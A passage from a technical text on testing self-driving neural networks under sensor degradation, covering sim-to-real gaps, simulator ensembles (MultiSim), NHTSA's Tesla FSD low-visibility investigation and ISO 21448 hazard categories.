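Even without an attack, a policy that passes in simulation can fail on a physical car. Stocco and colleagues compared simulated and physical driving on an indoor track 11 metres long. They trained the networks on 30 laps of human driving recorded in each environment. Before the tests, every network drove 50 laps in its own environment without leaving the track. The tests used one lap in each environment for every combination of network, image corruption and severity, or 285 laps per environment.

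| Result of the lap | Simulator | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track and returned | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 |

The number of laps with a failure was similar, at 197 and 206, but the physical car recovered much less often. The severity score, which also counts how early in the lap the car failed, was the same in both environments for 58% of the conditions. It was worse on the physical car for 27% and in the simulator for 15%. With one lap per condition, some of these differences are presumably due to chance.

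The simulator predicted performance on the car better for some corruptions than for others. Under pixel noise, the networks completed 15 of 60 laps without leaving the track in the simulator and 17 of 60 on the car. Under changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, they completed 18 of 45 in the simulator but only 7 of 45 on the car, so testing only in the simulator would have underestimated the effect of these changes.

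The small car's high failure rate under noise also contrasts with the results for the full-size car of Lambertenghi and colleagues, which coped with Gaussian, impulse and speckle noise at full strength. The same nominal severity level can mean different amounts of noise at different image sizes, and the small car's networks had learned from only 30 laps of one track. Independent noise disrupts a network little for its size, but enough of it will still make the network fail.

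In normal driving, steering angles did not differ statistically significantly between the simulator and the physical car, but the car's position on the track did. Comparing only steering angles would have suggested that the simulator was accurate. Dropout uncertainty was significantly higher on the physical car, though the effect ranged from negligible for DAVE-2 to large for Epoch. Using fewer passes on the car doesn't explain the increase, since that slightly lowers the estimated variance on average. A threshold set in the simulator would probably cause more false alarms on the car.

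Digital attacks, which add a fixed pattern to every camera image, showed the opposite trend, causing failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps and 22 of 36 physical ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that variation in real images makes the pattern less effective.

One way to deal with unreliable simulators is to use several. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a 70-metre road with three bends. The same steering policy stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, BeamNG and Donkey.

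Their method, MultiSim, searches for roads on which a policy fails in two simulators at once:

1. Generate a set of random roads.
2. Drive each road in both simulators and record the largest distance from the lane centre.
3. Favour roads where this distance is large in both simulators, where the two agree, and which differ from roads already tried.
4. Combine and alter the best roads to make new ones, and repeat until the time runs out.

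To check the results, Sorokin and colleagues ran a sample of the failing roads five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it happened every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method, which searched in two simulators separately and then combined the results, reached 65%.

The results behind these averages vary widely. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures found for DAVE-2 were valid, but only about 26% of those found for TCP were. The comparison with single-simulator searches is also somewhat uneven, because failures found with a single simulator had to recur five times in each of two other simulators, while MultiSim's had to recur five times in only one other.

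MultiSim discards failures that appear in one simulator but not in others, which saves engineers from investigating faults that may not exist. But it doesn't check whether a road that the policy passes in every simulator is safe in reality. On the small car, 25 of the 86 conditions that passed in simulation caused a physical failure. Several simulators could all miss such failures if they share a flaw, such as unrealistic lighting. Sorokin and colleagues did not test their roads on a physical car.

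An optional version of MultiSim skips roads where it predicts the simulators' results will differ. This can save time, but a tester concerned with safety may want to keep those roads and try them on a test track, since a failure that appears in only one simulator could be real.

### Crashes in reduced visibility

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive, detects degraded cameras. It opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024. The record closing that evaluation lists nine crashes, including one death and one injury. According to that record, FSD's degradation detection system failed, in reduced visibility, to recognize a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

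NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). This is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The same article reports that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from an estimated 2,410,002 in the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA was also looking into six more crashes that might be related, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters.

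According to its opening summary, NHTSA (2026) will assess whether the system can detect degradation when visibility is reduced and whether it alerts the driver with enough time to respond. The investigation also covers Tesla's updates to the detection system. Press accounts list the conditions as sun glare, fog and dust, and all three belong in a set of sensor perturbations.

The case was still open on 2 July 2026, when the regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for more information. Its letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still refers to a "potential failure", so NHTSA had not concluded that the system is defective. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the news site Electrek, the letter contained 24 requests due by 12 August, and the regulator is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow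 and removed its sound.

We can't calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes without knowing how far the cars drove in similar conditions. The documents described here also don't show whether FSD's detection system uses a network's uncertainty, so the crashes aren't evidence for or against dropout uncertainty.

They do show what a test of any such system has to measure. A detector that correctly recognizes glare only one second before a collision would score well on image classification but leave the driver too little time to react. A tester should record when the camera degraded, when the alert came, and how much time remained, and should also test the alert on people.

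### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Many of the failures in this section occur even though every component works as designed. A typical example is a camera blinded by the sun. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers this kind of risk under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, such as a broken circuit in a camera, and cybersecurity standards cover deliberate attacks.

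Grewal and colleagues describe two sources of failure that SOTIF highlights. One is unknown external conditions, such as weather absent from the training data. The other is uncertain conditions inside the system, such as faults in a network trained on too little data.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
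|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Confirm that the system handles them | Discover them where possible |
| Hazardous | Test them and reduce the risk | Search for them and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low |

"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, not to the network. A frozen camera image is a known hazard even though it does not raise the network's uncertainty. An unfamiliar animal might raise that uncertainty sharply and still be an unknown hazard, because nobody had thought to test for it.

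Sensor perturbation tests mainly provide evidence about known hazards. If developers have identified glare as a danger, they can use a closed-loop test to measure the brightness at which the policy starts to fail and how often it fails. To estimate the risk, they also need separate data on how often such glare occurs on the roads where the car will drive.

Dropout can help developers search for unknown hazards. They can run the network on many road recordings, rank the scenes by uncertainty and have people examine the most uncertain ones. The small-car experiment suggests that this finds failures faster than picking scenes at random. This ranking will miss errors the network makes with low uncertainty, so developers also need methods that do not depend on uncertainty, such as Fail2Drive's changed scenes, a search for difficult roads, and random samples of low-uncertainty driving.

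Long road tests provide evidence about the hazards that remain. If hazardous events occur independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Driving 3 million kilometres without a hazardous event shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such events is below about one per million kilometres. This result applies only to the same version of the policy on a similar mix of roads and weather. If the test fleet never drove in fog, the result doesn't apply to driving in fog.
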